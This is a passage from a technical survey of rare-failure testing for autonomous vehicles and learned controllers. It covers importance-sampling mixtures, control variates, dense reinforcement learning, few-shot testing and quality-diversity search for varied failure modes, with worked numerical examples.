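If the only aim is to find as many failures as possible in a fixed pool, the best cut-off flags about as many cases as the tester can run. This is top-k selection with k equal to the number of runs available, and the predictor only has to rank cases well, not give calibrated probabilities. In the PredatorPrey pool with 1,000 failures, 460 runs would find about 144 failures at a cut-off of 0.5, but only 16 if spread evenly over everything above 0.1. With 8,900 runs, the tester could use a cut-off of 0.3 and find about 705.

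When the budget is flexible, the cost of a run and the value of a discovery determine the cut-off. A case is worth running if

f̂(x) > cost of the run / value of finding the failure.

If a test on a track costs $2,000 and finding a failure before release is worth $100,000, the cut-off is a 2% chance of failure. The 1,008 flagged cases in the earlier example fail 0.8% of the time on average, so running them all on the track would cost $2 million and find failures worth $800,000. Running them all in simulation would cost $16, at the 1.6 cents per run of the truck planner described earlier. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, and it overstates the value of near-duplicates, since finding a known failure again is worth much less than finding it the first time.

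At five minutes each, the 1,008 cases would take a human reviewer 84 hours to watch. A team could run all of them in the simulator and send the reviewer only the 8 failures and some of the closest near misses. For human review, a small k with varied cases is better than a cut-off, because the reviewer's time is fixed and repeated examples of the same crash add little.

A team that wants evidence of safety needs high recall, so it should set a low cut-off, accept many false alarms and reserve some of its test runs for randomly chosen cases. A team selecting training data should use sampling weights like those of Guillen-Perez, because a controller trained only on emergencies may get worse at normal driving.

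A team can also set both limits and run at most k of the cases above the cut-off. If 1,008 cases are above the cut-off and the team can run only 300, it should record that it did not run the other 708, or the 998,992 cases below the cut-off.

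## Using the cases that were not selected

In the earlier pool of a million scenarios, the predictor left two of the ten failures below the cut-off. The tester never runs scenarios below the cut-off, so only further runs can reveal those failures. Searches also discard runs they have already made, such as the 900 safer runs at each level of subset simulation and all but the last batch of the cross-entropy method. The tester knows how those runs ended and can reuse them without more simulation. Most of them passed, which shows where the controller is safe and can make an estimate of the failure rate more precise.

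### Random checks of the unselected pool

The simplest way to look for missed failures is to run a random sample of the scenarios below the cut-off. If all n of these checks pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 3/n of the unselected pool fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this bound, which also covers checks that find failures. The bound is the highest failure rate at which the probability of finding k or fewer failures in n checks is at least 5%. It is about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two.

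Suppose the selected scenarios have total probability s under the natural distribution. If n scenarios sampled from the rest of that distribution all run without failure, then with about 95% confidence, missed failures add at most (1 − s) × 3/n to the overall failure rate.

Random checks work well when the predictor has missed a common kind of failure. Suppose it never learned that low sun blinds the camera, and the resulting failures make up 0.5% of the unselected pool. Then 600 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But 3,000 checks have only a 0.6% chance of finding either of the two failures left in the pool of a million. If all 3,000 pass, the tester can conclude only that the pool contains fewer than about 1,000 failures. The tester would need about 775,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two.

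The bound applies to the predictor and cut-off that the tester fixed before the checks. If the tester retrains the predictor on the results, the new unselected pool needs new checks.

### Mixing random runs into the search

Random checks can also be part of the search, as in the selection rule of Yang and colleagues, which draws a random share ε of its runs from the whole natural distribution and the rest from above the cut-off. Let S be the set of scenarios above the cut-off and s its total natural probability. Restricting p(x) to S and rescaling it gives p(x)/s, so the proposal distribution is

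q(x) = εp(x) + (1 − ε)p(x)/s if x is in S,

q(x) = εp(x) otherwise.

Dividing p(x) by q(x) gives the importance weights:

w(x) = 1 / (ε + (1 − ε)/s) if x is in S,

w(x) = 1/ε otherwise.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and S contains 1% of natural scenarios. A selected case then has a weight of 1/(0.05 + 95), or about 0.0105, and an unselected case has a weight of 20, 1,900 times as much. Of 1,000 runs, about 950 are in S and 50 are outside it. If a tenth of the selected runs fail, those 95 failures contribute 95 × 0.0105/1,000 = 0.001 to the estimated failure rate. A single failure among the 50 unselected runs adds 20/1,000 = 0.02, which raises the estimate to 0.021.

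If one unselected scenario in 10,000 fails, the true rate is 0.0011. About 199 tests in 200 will then include no unselected failure, and their estimates will typically be 9% too low. The remaining test will give an estimate about 19 times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many tests, but the tester usually runs only one.

A larger random share makes the estimate steadier but finds fewer failures. The table continues the same example.

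| Random share ε | Weight, selected | Weight, unselected | Runs that fail | Runs for a 10% error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 20 | 9.5% | 165,000 |
| 20% | 0.012 | 5 | 8.0% | 42,000 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 2 | 5.1% | 18,000 |
| 75% | 0.039 | 1.3 | 2.6% | 14,000 |
| 100% (random testing) | 1 | 1 | 0.11% | 91,000 |

A random share of 5% finds the most failures, but it measures the failure rate less efficiently than random testing. When the random share ε is small, the mixture needs about u/ε times as many runs as random testing for an equally precise estimate, where u is the share of the failure rate that comes from unselected scenarios. Here u is 9%, so the ratio is 1.8. The mixture saves runs only if u is smaller than ε. For the retrained PredatorPrey network, which had a recall of 14% at a cut-off of 0.5, a random share of 5% would give a ratio of about 17. A tester who wants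 both a list of failures and a failure rate should use a small ε for the search and a larger one for the estimate.

### What a cap on the weights achieves

Statisticians call this kind of proposal a defensive mixture. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that if a fraction ε of the draws comes from the natural distribution, no weight can exceed 1/ε, whatever the rest of the proposal is. In the earlier two-sided example, a failure at −4 had a weight of 26 billion under N(4,1). If 5% of the draws come from the natural distribution instead, its weight is 20. Lorek and colleagues' method limits how narrow each Gaussian can be, which ensures a finite variance but doesn't cap the weights in this way.

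The cap does not help the tester find the failure. About 22 of 450 runs would come from the natural distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is 0.07%.

The random share could also shrink during a search, as the heavy-tailed component does in Gao and Karniadakis. But the cap of 1/ε would rise as the share fell, so the batch used for the final estimate would still need a reasonable random share.

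With many components, the tester has to choose what share of the draws each one gets. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) adjusts these shares to reduce the variance, but gives every component at least about 0.1% of the draws. On a rare-event problem with 108 Gaussians of various positions and widths, plus the natural distribution, optimising the shares gave a roughly 25-fold gain.

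*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that a mixture at every time step does not cap the weight of a whole run. With ε = 0.05, each step's factor is at most 20, but the product over 50 steps can reach 10⁶⁵. The paper smooths the weights while the proposal is still being learned. A tester can also limit every run's weight to 20 by deciding once, before the run starts, whether the entire run will follow the natural distribution.

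A cap also makes it possible to calculate a confidence bound from weighted runs, for which the rule of three is invalid. Dietrich and colleagues derive one from the average and sample variance V of the weighted outcomes, in which safe runs count as zero. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most

average + √(7.4V/N) + 8.6/(ε(N − 1)).

The last term is large when the random share is small. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, it is 0.17, so the test cannot show that the failure rate is below 17%. Reducing the term to 0.001 takes 172,000 runs, whereas 3,000 random runs without a failure give the same bound. The weighted bound is better when failures are common enough for random testing to find many of them and the search has located nearly all of the failure region. In a test of cars braking behind one another, the gap between the weighted bound and the true rate shrank in proportion to 1/N,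 while the gap for the random-testing bound shrank in proportion to 1/√N.

### Reusing runs from earlier rounds

Instead of estimating the failure rate from the last cross-entropy batch alone, a tester can treat all the batches as one sample from a mixture. If batch k contains N_k of the N runs and came from the proposal q_k, the combined proposal is

q(x) = (N₁/N)q₁(x) + (N₂/N)q₂(x) + … ,

and every run has the weight p(x)/q(x). Computing these weights requires only the formulas of the proposals.

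The earlier cross-entropy example had three search rounds of 1,000 runs, with proposals centred on 0, 1.75 and 3.32. A final batch of 1,000 runs from the proposal centred on 4.23 contains about 590 failures. The second and third search rounds contain about 260 more, which can also contribute to the estimate. The first round came from the natural distribution and makes up a quarter of the total, so it serves as a defensive component and caps every weight at 4, whereas a failure at −4.2 would have a weight of 400 billion under the last proposal alone.

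Reuse introduces a small bias because the earlier runs determined the later proposals. The weights correct only for how the tester drew the scenarios, not for changes to the controller. If engineers have changed the controller since an earlier round, a scenario that passed in that round may now fail.

### Safe runs as training data

Safe runs are also useful for training a failure predictor. A safe run is especially informative when the scenario scored above the cut-off, because it corrects a false alarm.

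But a search draws its scenarios from q(x), so selected scenarios are far more common in its results than in natural use. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues multiply each run's training error by p(x)/q(x). They also adjust for training on equal numbers of passes and failures. They tested the correction on their mixture of three predictors, in which the best predictor should receive nearly all the weight.

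| Task | Weight of the best predictor, corrected | Weight of the best predictor, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| PredatorPrey | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| CoopNavi | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.93 | 0.59 |

These results are for a random share of 5% and a cut-off of 0.5 after 150,000 tests. The correction did not always help. With a cut-off of 0.1 in CoopNavi, the best predictor's weight was 0.38 with the correction and 0.60 without it.

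### Control variates

Scenarios that the tester has scored but never run can also improve an estimate. Suppose 14 of 10,000 random runs at the crossing fail, a rate of 0.0014. A predictor gives those 10,000 scenarios an average failure probability of 0.0015, but its average over a million natural scenarios is only 0.0012. The sample was therefore more dangerous than usual, and 0.0014 is probably too high. Subtracting the difference between the two averages, 0.0003, gives a corrected estimate of 0.0011.

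The predictor serves here as a control variate, a quantity that varies together with the outcome and has a known average. Let Y be the weighted outcome w(x)c(x), h(x) the control variate and θ its known average under the distribution from which the tester draws the runs. The adjusted estimate is the average over all runs of

Y − β(h(x) − θ).

For a fixed β, the added term averages to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictor is poor. The best β is the covariance of Y and h divided by the variance of h. With that β, the estimate's variance falls to 1 − r² times its original size, where r is the correlation between Y and h. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed to about a fifth.

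Such high correlations are hard to reach with random runs when failures are rare. For a calibrated predictor, r² is roughly the average probability it assigns to the scenarios that fail. If that average is 10%, the adjustment saves only about a tenth of the runs. The adjustment can save far more with importance sampling, where much of the variance comes from the weights.

### Sparse control variates

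Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, build control variates from the proposal distribution itself. Their proposal q mixes several components q_j, each based on a different surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the tested car. Each component supplies the control variate

q_j(x)/q(x) − 1.

The control variate q_j(x)/q(x) − 1 averages zero under q because the probabilities in q_j sum to one. If q_j were the ideal proposal, Y would equal P × q_j(x)/q(x). Subtracting P times the control variate would then leave exactly P for every run, so the estimate would have no variance. Safe runs also affect the estimate, because their control variates are not zero even though Y is.

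The number of control variates grows too quickly if every time step needs its own choice of component. Ten components and ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second give about 10¹⁰² combinations. The method therefore changes the natural distribution only at critical moments, when another vehicle's manoeuvre could cause a crash, and builds control variates for those moments alone. It groups the runs by their number of critical moments, fits the values of β in each group by linear regression, and adds the results, weighted by group size.

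The researchers tested the method on a car overtaking a slower vehicle that might cut in front of it. Each run lasted up to 20 seconds, and more than 1,400 numbers described the scenario. The tested car followed a rule-based driving model, not a learned controller. The table gives the average number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence.

| Method | Runs needed |
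|---|---|
| Random testing | 120 million |
| Importance sampling | 8.7 million |
| Importance sampling with sparse control variates | 1.3 million |

The adjustment happens after testing and requires no new runs. Across 12 settings of the driving model, it reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 6.8 to 13.4. The gain was smallest when the tested car was identical to one of the surrogate models, because importance sampling already worked comparatively well in that case.

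Fitting β to the same runs that it adjusts biases the estimate, though the researchers consider this bias negligible in most cases. Fitting β on half the runs and applying it to the other half would avoid the bias. Control variates reduce the scatter of the estimate but cannot correct for a missed failure region.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Critical moments also matter when a tester trains an adversary. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues remove the uncritical moments from the training data and join the critical ones together.

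A moment is uncritical if nothing the adversary does there changes the expected outcome. Each moment contributes an estimate of Q(s, a) × ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) to the training gradient, where π(a|s) is the probability that the adversary takes action a in state s. At an uncritical moment, Q has the same value V(s) for every action, so the average contribution is

Σ π(a|s) × V(s) × ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = V(s) × ∇ Σ π(a|s) = V(s) × ∇1 = 0.

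The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Leaving the moment out therefore removes random scatter without changing the average gradient. The theorem on the curse of rarity, described earlier, gives the size of the gain.

Joining the critical moments helps the adversary learn which early action led to a crash. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into its path. Ordinary training has to pass the reward back through the 28 uneventful steps between the two manoeuvres, but dense training skips those steps by treating the manoeuvres as consecutive.

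In a highway simulation with eight adversarial vehicles, the method discarded 99.3% of time steps and 80.5% of runs entirely. An adversary trained on the remaining data learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

#### Estimating the crash rate

Feng and colleagues then trained the surrounding traffic as a proposal distribution. A neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre, and the other vehicles drive naturally. A safe run earns zero reward, and a crash earns

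−(weight under the policy in training) × (weight under the policy that collected the run).

Maximising the average reward minimises the variance of the crash-rate estimate. But if the policy collects its own training runs, it can also improve its reward by avoiding the kinds of crash that have large weights. Feng and colleagues found that a policy trained this way underestimated the crash rate, so they collected the training runs with a fixed policy that made the adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time.

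The next table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
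| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The published speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times combines the simulated and track results. However, the track tests used a simpler traffic model because the full one would still have required about 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests did not cover its ability to detect them. The speed-up counts only testing, not training, which used 500 processor cores.

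To check for bias on the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues compared 3.15 million tests in trained traffic with 234 million in natural traffic. The crash rates agreed, and so did the breakdown by crash type. But at a natural crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million, the natural tests included only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal an error in the rarer types.

#### When the test for criticality is wrong

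Dropping a moment from training is harmless only if the moment is uncritical. Feng and colleagues judge this with an approximate upper limit on the probability of a crash within about one second, and they warn that the moments kept must include all the critical ones. Suppose the calculation assumes that the tested car detects every vehicle, but its camera misses white trucks against a bright sky. The calculation would rate a truck pulling out well ahead as uncritical, so training would drop that moment and the adversary would never learn to exploit the fault.

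Traffic at those moments still follows the natural distribution, so such a crash can occur in a test, with a weight of about 1. The average crash in the trained two-lane traffic has a weight of about 0.00005, so one missed-truck crash would count as much as 20,000 ordinary ones. Even if these crashes doubled the true crash rate, a test of 91,000 runs would have about a 1.4% chance of including one, so nearly every test would give about half the true rate. A looser threshold for criticality makes this error less likely but leaves more noise in the training data.

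### Few-shot testing

When a tester can afford only a handful of runs, each one has to represent many scenarios that nobody will run. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, choose 5, 10 or 20 scenarios and give each one the weight

w(xᵢ) = Σ S(xᵢ, x)p(x), summed over all scenarios x.

The similarity S(xᵢ, x) measures how closely scenario x resembles the chosen scenario xᵢ. For each x, the similarities to all the chosen scenarios add up to 1, so the weights of the chosen scenarios also add up to 1. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the chosen scenarios that end in a crash. If three scenarios represent 95%, 4.7% and 0.3% of natural driving and only the last ends in a crash, the estimate is 0.3%.

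A neural network learns the similarities from four surrogate driving models, whose results in every scenario are known. Training minimises the largest error in estimated crash rate among the four models, and the method then adjusts the chosen scenarios to reduce that error further. Most of the chosen scenarios end up near the boundary between crashing and not crashing, where the surrogate models disagree.

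Li and colleagues tested the method on scenarios in which another vehicle cuts in. They described each scenario by the distance to that vehicle and the rate at which the distance was changing. The table gives the average relative error for a rule-based car that crashed in 0.3% of natural scenarios.

| Method | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 197% | 194% | 188% |
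| Evenly spread scenarios | 113% | 97% | 59% |
| Hand-designed similarity | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Learned similarity | 24% | 20% | 13% |

Random testing usually produces no crashes, which gives an estimated crash rate of zero, but a single crash in five tests gives an estimate of 20%. With 20 tests, estimates using the learned similarity had average errors of 14% and 23% for two safer cars. The errors depend on which scenarios the optimisation selects. For the safest car, about 1% of the 20-test sets gave an error of 43% or more.

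The method also gives an upper bound on the error, but only for cars whose crash probability in every scenario is a weighted average of the surrogate models' probabilities. With ten tests, that bound was 1.5 in 10,000, and the errors for all 1,000 simulated cars of this kind were within it. The three cars in the main experiment did not meet this condition, and their average errors ranged from 2.0 to 6.1 in 10,000.

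Learned controllers are likely to depart further from simple surrogate models. The hill-climbing controller described earlier failed in a thin, irregular region surrounded by safe scenarios. If a region like that lies within the 95% of driving that one chosen scenario represents, the chosen run will probably pass and the estimate will omit those failures. If the chosen run is inside the region, the estimated crash rate will be at least 95%.

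## Finding many different failures

A search that returns 500 collisions at the crossing may have found the same fault each time. An adversary gets a higher reward for finding a likelier version of a known crash, an evolutionary search creates new scenarios from the most dangerous ones it has found, and a failure predictor gives its highest scores to scenarios similar to known failures. All three methods favour improving on an old failure over looking for a new kind.

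Xu and colleagues recorded an extreme case with DonkeyCar, which steers from camera images. Their genetic search started from roads on which the car had failed during training, and the world model scored the changes. On average, 36.8 of the 50 roads it proposed led to failures, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of roads already in the training log. The other 3.8 fell into only 1.1 groups of similar behaviour. When the same world models ranked 3,000 fresh roads instead, the top 50 contained 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. They suspect that the predictor was too accurate for this kind of search. It may have located the cluster of failures around each starting road so well that small changes kept reproducing the same crash. The search found 6.7 new failures with a less accurate predictor, perhaps because noisier scores let it drift away from the cluster.

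Finding the same kind of failure repeatedly misleads the engineers who repair the controller. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) warn in *RADIUM* that retraining a controller on a set dominated by one kind of failure overfits it to that kind. If 480 of 500 collisions involve a pedestrian who steps out late, retraining will correct almost entirely for that case, regardless of how much of the real risk it accounts for.

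It also distorts estimates of that risk. A proposal distribution built from such a list underestimates the failure rate, as it did for the pendulum that could fall either way.

### Scenarios, behaviours and causes

Two failures can differ in their scenarios, in what the controller did, or in the fault behind them. Suppose the tester has four collisions from the crossing:

| Collision | Walking speed | Light level | Car's speed at impact | Cause |
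|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m/s | 10% | 12 m/s | Camera fails in poor light |
| B | 3.0 m/s | 10% | 12 m/s | Camera fails in poor light |
| C | 1.1 m/s | 10% | 3 m/s | Camera fails in poor light |
| D | 1.0 m/s | 14% | 11 m/s | Planner expects her to stop |

An engineer has studied collision A and has time to study one more. If the engineer picks the collision farthest from A, the choice is B when distance is measured between scenarios, because the pedestrian runs in B. It is C when distance is measured between behaviours, because in C the camera detected the pedestrian just in time for some braking. Neither measure selects D, the only collision that would reveal a second fault, because D is almost the same as A on both.

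The cause of a failure matters most for repair, but it is unknown until someone investigates. *DriveFuzz* (2022) replayed the recorded misbehaviour of two driving programs and traced it to 34 bugs, of which 18 were in one program, 13 in the other and 3 in the simulator. A search cannot investigate like this after every run, so it has to use the distance between scenarios or behaviours as a substitute for cause.

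Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *DiCriTest*, use three such substitutes. Coverage divides the range of every setting into intervals and counts the resulting cells that contain a failure. Scenario distance is the average over all pairs of failures,

2/(Q(Q − 1)) × Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where Q is the number of failures. For behaviour, they fit a mixture of Gaussians to the trajectories of earlier runs and calculate how probable each new trajectory is under it. A low average means that the controller keeps doing unfamiliar things.

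### Rewarding novelty

The variety term V in the adversary's reward, described earlier, is often the average distance from a run's behaviour to the three most similar behaviours on record. If earlier crashes had impact speeds of 10, 11 and 12 metres per second, a new crash at 11 has a V of 0.67 and one at 3 has a V of 8. After a few more crashes near 3, V falls there too, and the search shifts to other speeds.

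The tester still has to weigh V against danger. *The Pursuit of Diversity* avoids choosing a weight by treating predicted failure and variety as separate objectives. The search drops a scenario only if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. This extension of Indago found more unique failures than the original on all three of the study's tasks. In the later comparison by Xu and colleagues, it found 5.7 new parking failures in 50 runs. The best ordinary Indago search found 5.4 with one predictor and 11.2 with an average of ten predictors. Better predictions therefore helped far more than adding the second objective.

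The original Indago has no novelty term, yet Biagiola and Tonella found its failing scenarios to be 77% more diverse than those from sampling, and the resulting behaviours 74% more diverse. Starting the search from recorded failures may explain part of this diversity.

Novelty search repeatedly changes the scenarios whose behaviour was most unusual, regardless of how dangerous they were, so it can be used even when the simulator reports only pass or fail.

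### Keeping the worst case in every cell

Quality-diversity search looks for the most dangerous scenario of every kind. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, sorts runs into a grid of behaviours. At the crossing, one axis might be the moment when the car first brakes and the other its speed when it is closest to the pedestrian. Ten intervals on each axis make 100 cells. The search then works like this:

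1. Run a few hundred random scenarios and put each run in the cell that matches its behaviour. If several runs share a cell, keep the one with the smallest gap.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a small change to its scenario.
3. Run the changed scenario and find the cell for its behaviour, which may be a different cell.
4. Store the new scenario if that cell is empty or if its gap is smaller than that of the scenario already there.
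5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The search compares each run only with others in its cell. It can therefore keep a near miss of 40 centimetres even after finding hundreds of collisions in other cells, and a later change to that run may produce a new kind of collision. Subset simulation would have discarded the near miss. In Breitung's example of a misleading score, a grid with an axis for u₁ would have kept the branch that caused 99% of the failures.

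Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested MAP-Elites and novelty search on three learned controllers: one that lands a spacecraft, one that walks a two-legged robot over obstacles, and one that drives a taxi around a small map. They repeated each search ten times, using 5,000 runs and a 50-by-50 grid each time. The score was the controller's total reward, with lower rewards counting as worse. The table shows the change compared with random testing.

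| Task | MAP-Elites: failures | MAP-Elites: cells with a failure | Novelty search: failures | Novelty search: cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | +206% | +189% | +152% | +138% |
| Walker | +30% | No clear change | +56% | No clear change |
| Taxi | +12% | No clear change | −23% | No clear change |

For the lander, the number of cells grew only about as fast as the number of failures, so the extra variety may come just from having more failures. For the walker, finding up to 56% more failures did not fill any more cells. The results of novelty search also varied widely between repetitions, and Mazouni and colleagues advise against using it alone.

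They also measured variety by how far apart the final states of the failed runs were. For the lander, these were up to 30% closer together than under random testing, even though the failures filled almost three times as many cells. The grid recorded where and how fast the craft first touched the ground. Mazouni and colleagues think the craft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape, which an engineer could count as one fault or several.

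### A robot arm and a football team

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for failures of a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot works out which bottle the person wants and helps to reach it, using a planning algorithm rather than a trained network. A scenario consists of the bottles' positions and five sideways errors in the person's path, and the run fails if the arm has not reached the right bottle after ten seconds.

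The researchers gave each method 10,000 runs and measured the share of cells it reached. CMA-ES is an optimiser that searches for the single worst scenario.

| Grid axes | Random testing | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between bottles, rationality of the person's input | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance between bottles, size of the person's errors | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| The same, with three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

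Random testing covers so little because evenly spread settings do not produce evenly spread behaviours. Each of the five errors is a random number between −5 and 5 centimetres, and the grid uses the square root of the sum of their squares, which averages 6.3 centimetres and can reach 11. This value is small only when all five errors are small, so a random scenario falls in the lowest tenth of the range only about once in 11,000 draws.

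The most surprising failure was in that corner, where the arm stopped at the first bottle if the second stood directly behind it, even with a nearly perfect user. In another part of the grid, a very noisy user led the arm to the wrong bottle. The two failures were far apart on the user-error axis, but both came from a cost function that favored a nearby bottle too strongly. Removing one term from the function fixed both examples.

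A learned team of footballers gave a longer list of faults. TiZero, which trained for 45 days, controls ten players a side in a simulated match. In *MADRID*, the method of Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, a scenario sets the starting positions of 20 players and the ball. The grid has 160 cells for the ball's position, repeated for each of 51 reference players: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. The score is an estimate of regret,

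V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero),

where V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 otherwise. Regret is low in a hopeless position where the reference does no better, which keeps the search from collecting failures that nobody could avoid.

In random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is the stronger player. A weaker reference did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions the search stored. That share may be too high, because Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four repetitions of each position and a cell keeps its highest score, so lucky results tend to stay. Rerunning the stored positions would correct the estimate.

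The researchers then watched the highest-scoring positions and found several separate weaknesses. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, failed to tackle slow-moving opponents, took shots from narrow angles and ignored better-placed teammates. The grid recorded only where the ball was, so none of these weaknesses was one of its axes.

### Clustering failures after the search

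Clustering can sort a long list of failures from any search. The tester describes each failed run by a list of numbers, groups runs whose lists are similar, and sends one case from each group to an engineer. The most likely case in each group is a sensible one to send. If the runs have importance weights, summing the weights in each group also shows how much that failure mode contributes to the failure rate.

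Xu and colleagues described each DonkeyCar crash by the car's distance from the centre of the road at every time step. They padded the shorter runs with zeros and grouped the results with k-means, which assigns every run to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they stop changing. Zero also means that the car is in the middle of the road, so the padding can make two identical swerves look different if one happens a second later than the other.

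The result also depends on k, so Xu and colleagues repeated the count for every k from 2 to 40. When they ranked fresh scenarios, the world model covered the most groups at almost every k in the parking and humanoid tasks. For DonkeyCar, several other predictors covered more groups at small k and the world model led only at larger k, so reporting a single k could have changed which predictor appeared best.

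In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) compare failures by their events instead of by vehicle positions. They tested two learned highway drivers against one adversarial vehicle and discarded collisions in which that vehicle had cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance. They turned each remaining collision into a sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, so small differences in timing matter less. They then linked each sequence to the ones most similar to it and looked for tightly connected groups in the resulting network. This reduced about 200 unique failures per driver to roughly 12 patterns, few enough for a person to examine by hand.

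Clustering cannot add failures that the search missed. It would also probably group A and D from the crossing table together, and an engineer who received only A would never see the planner's fault.

### Sampling failures and repairing them

Dawson and colleagues get variety by sampling from a distribution over failures instead of maximising danger. If J(x) is the cost of a run and J* the cost at which it counts as a failure, they sample scenarios in proportion to

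p(x) × exp(−τ[J* − J(x)]₊).

The bracket is roughly the amount by which the run falls short of failure, so the formula is close to the smooth penalty in neural bridge sampling. As τ rises from 0 to 1, the weight of a run that falls short by one unit drops to 37% of its natural value. The function levels off for runs beyond the threshold, so even the worst crash has at most 2.7 times the weight of one that barely counts as a failure. The weighting therefore does little to push the search towards a single extreme case.

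The samples come from Markov chains, which again use the gradient of the cost if the simulator provides one. Random noise in each step helps a chain leave a narrow region, and raising τ slowly lets the scenarios spread out before the failure regions separate.

RADIUM alternates this search with repair. In each round, it first adjusts a population of controllers, favouring those that avoid the current failures and stay close to the original. It then samples new failures for the adjusted controllers, because a controller that avoids every old failure may have new ones.

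For a simulated car that drives from camera images, the repair lowered the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 random runs. On a real one-tenth-scale car, the rate fell from 25% to 5%, but each controller had only 20 trials, so this was a drop from five failures to one. If the two controllers were equally safe, a difference at least that large would still occur about 18% of the time.

Across the simulated tasks without cameras, the repaired controllers failed less often than those retrained on the worst cases alone. This supports the argument for variety only indirectly, because the published measures are failure rates and costs, not the number of different failures found. The listed settings also use small populations of five or ten scenarios, which can represent at most ten failure modes at a time. In the highway task, where the car is supposed to overtake two others, the repaired controller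 became less aggressive and gave up the risky overtaking manoeuvre. The failure rate alone would not distinguish giving up the manoeuvre from learning to overtake safely.

When failures are rare, the formula can still produce mostly non-failures. If 4.4% of natural scenarios fail and the rest fall short of failure by one unit, only about 11% of the samples at τ = 1 are failures. To sample more failures, the tester would have to rescale the cost, which makes it harder for a chain to move between failure regions.

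### What variety costs

Testing new parts of the scenario space leaves fewer runs for parts where failures are known to be common. DiCriTest switches between the two. It counts the tests and failures in every cell of a grid over the settings. While the recent share of failures stays above a limit, it makes small changes to scenarios whose outcome is sensitive to such changes. When the share drops below the limit, it moves to untested cells. With probability α, it picks one next to a cell where many tests failed. Otherwise, it picks any untested cell.

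Chu and colleagues compared it with random testing and MDPFuzz, which changes earlier scenarios and keeps those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. The table shows results from 100,000 runs of a neural network that steers small aircraft away from collisions. The first two failure counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Failures | Cells with a failure | Average distance between scenarios | Familiarity of trajectories |
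|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 358 | 303 | 7,045 | 0.00000014 |
| MDPFuzz | 799 | 98 | 7,007 | 0.0055 |
| DiCriTest | 973 | 135 | 6,211 | 0.0041 |

Random testing found the fewest failures but scored best on all three measures of variety. DiCriTest reached more cells than MDPFuzz, but its failures were closer together. Across five tasks, DiCriTest found an average of 56% more failures than MDPFuzz. Much of that average comes from one task with only 600 runs, where it found 183% more. The average for the other four tasks was 24%.

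The choice of α shows how hard it is to balance the number of failures against their variety. Chu and colleagues describe a high α as producing more failures and less variety. In the collision-avoidance task, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the failures from 752 to 820, but coverage also rose, from 98 cells to 150, while the average distance fell. They recommend 0.8 because it had the highest combined score, 0.66 against 0.64 for α = 1. That score gives a weight of 0.5 to the number of failures and 0.2 to coverage, and moving 0.05 from the number of failures to coverage would put α = 1 ahead.

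Searching for varied failures can also produce less likely ones. MAP-Elites fills a cell with pedestrians who sprint backwards as readily as one with pedestrians who hesitate. A tester can change the rule in step 4 so that each cell keeps its most likely failure, and then repair the cells in order of probability. But 5,000 runs over a grid of 2,500 cells average only two per cell, and many of those cells may not matter. The selection rule of Parashar and colleagues likewise gave up some failures for broader coverage in a small set of tests.

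### Who decides what counts as different

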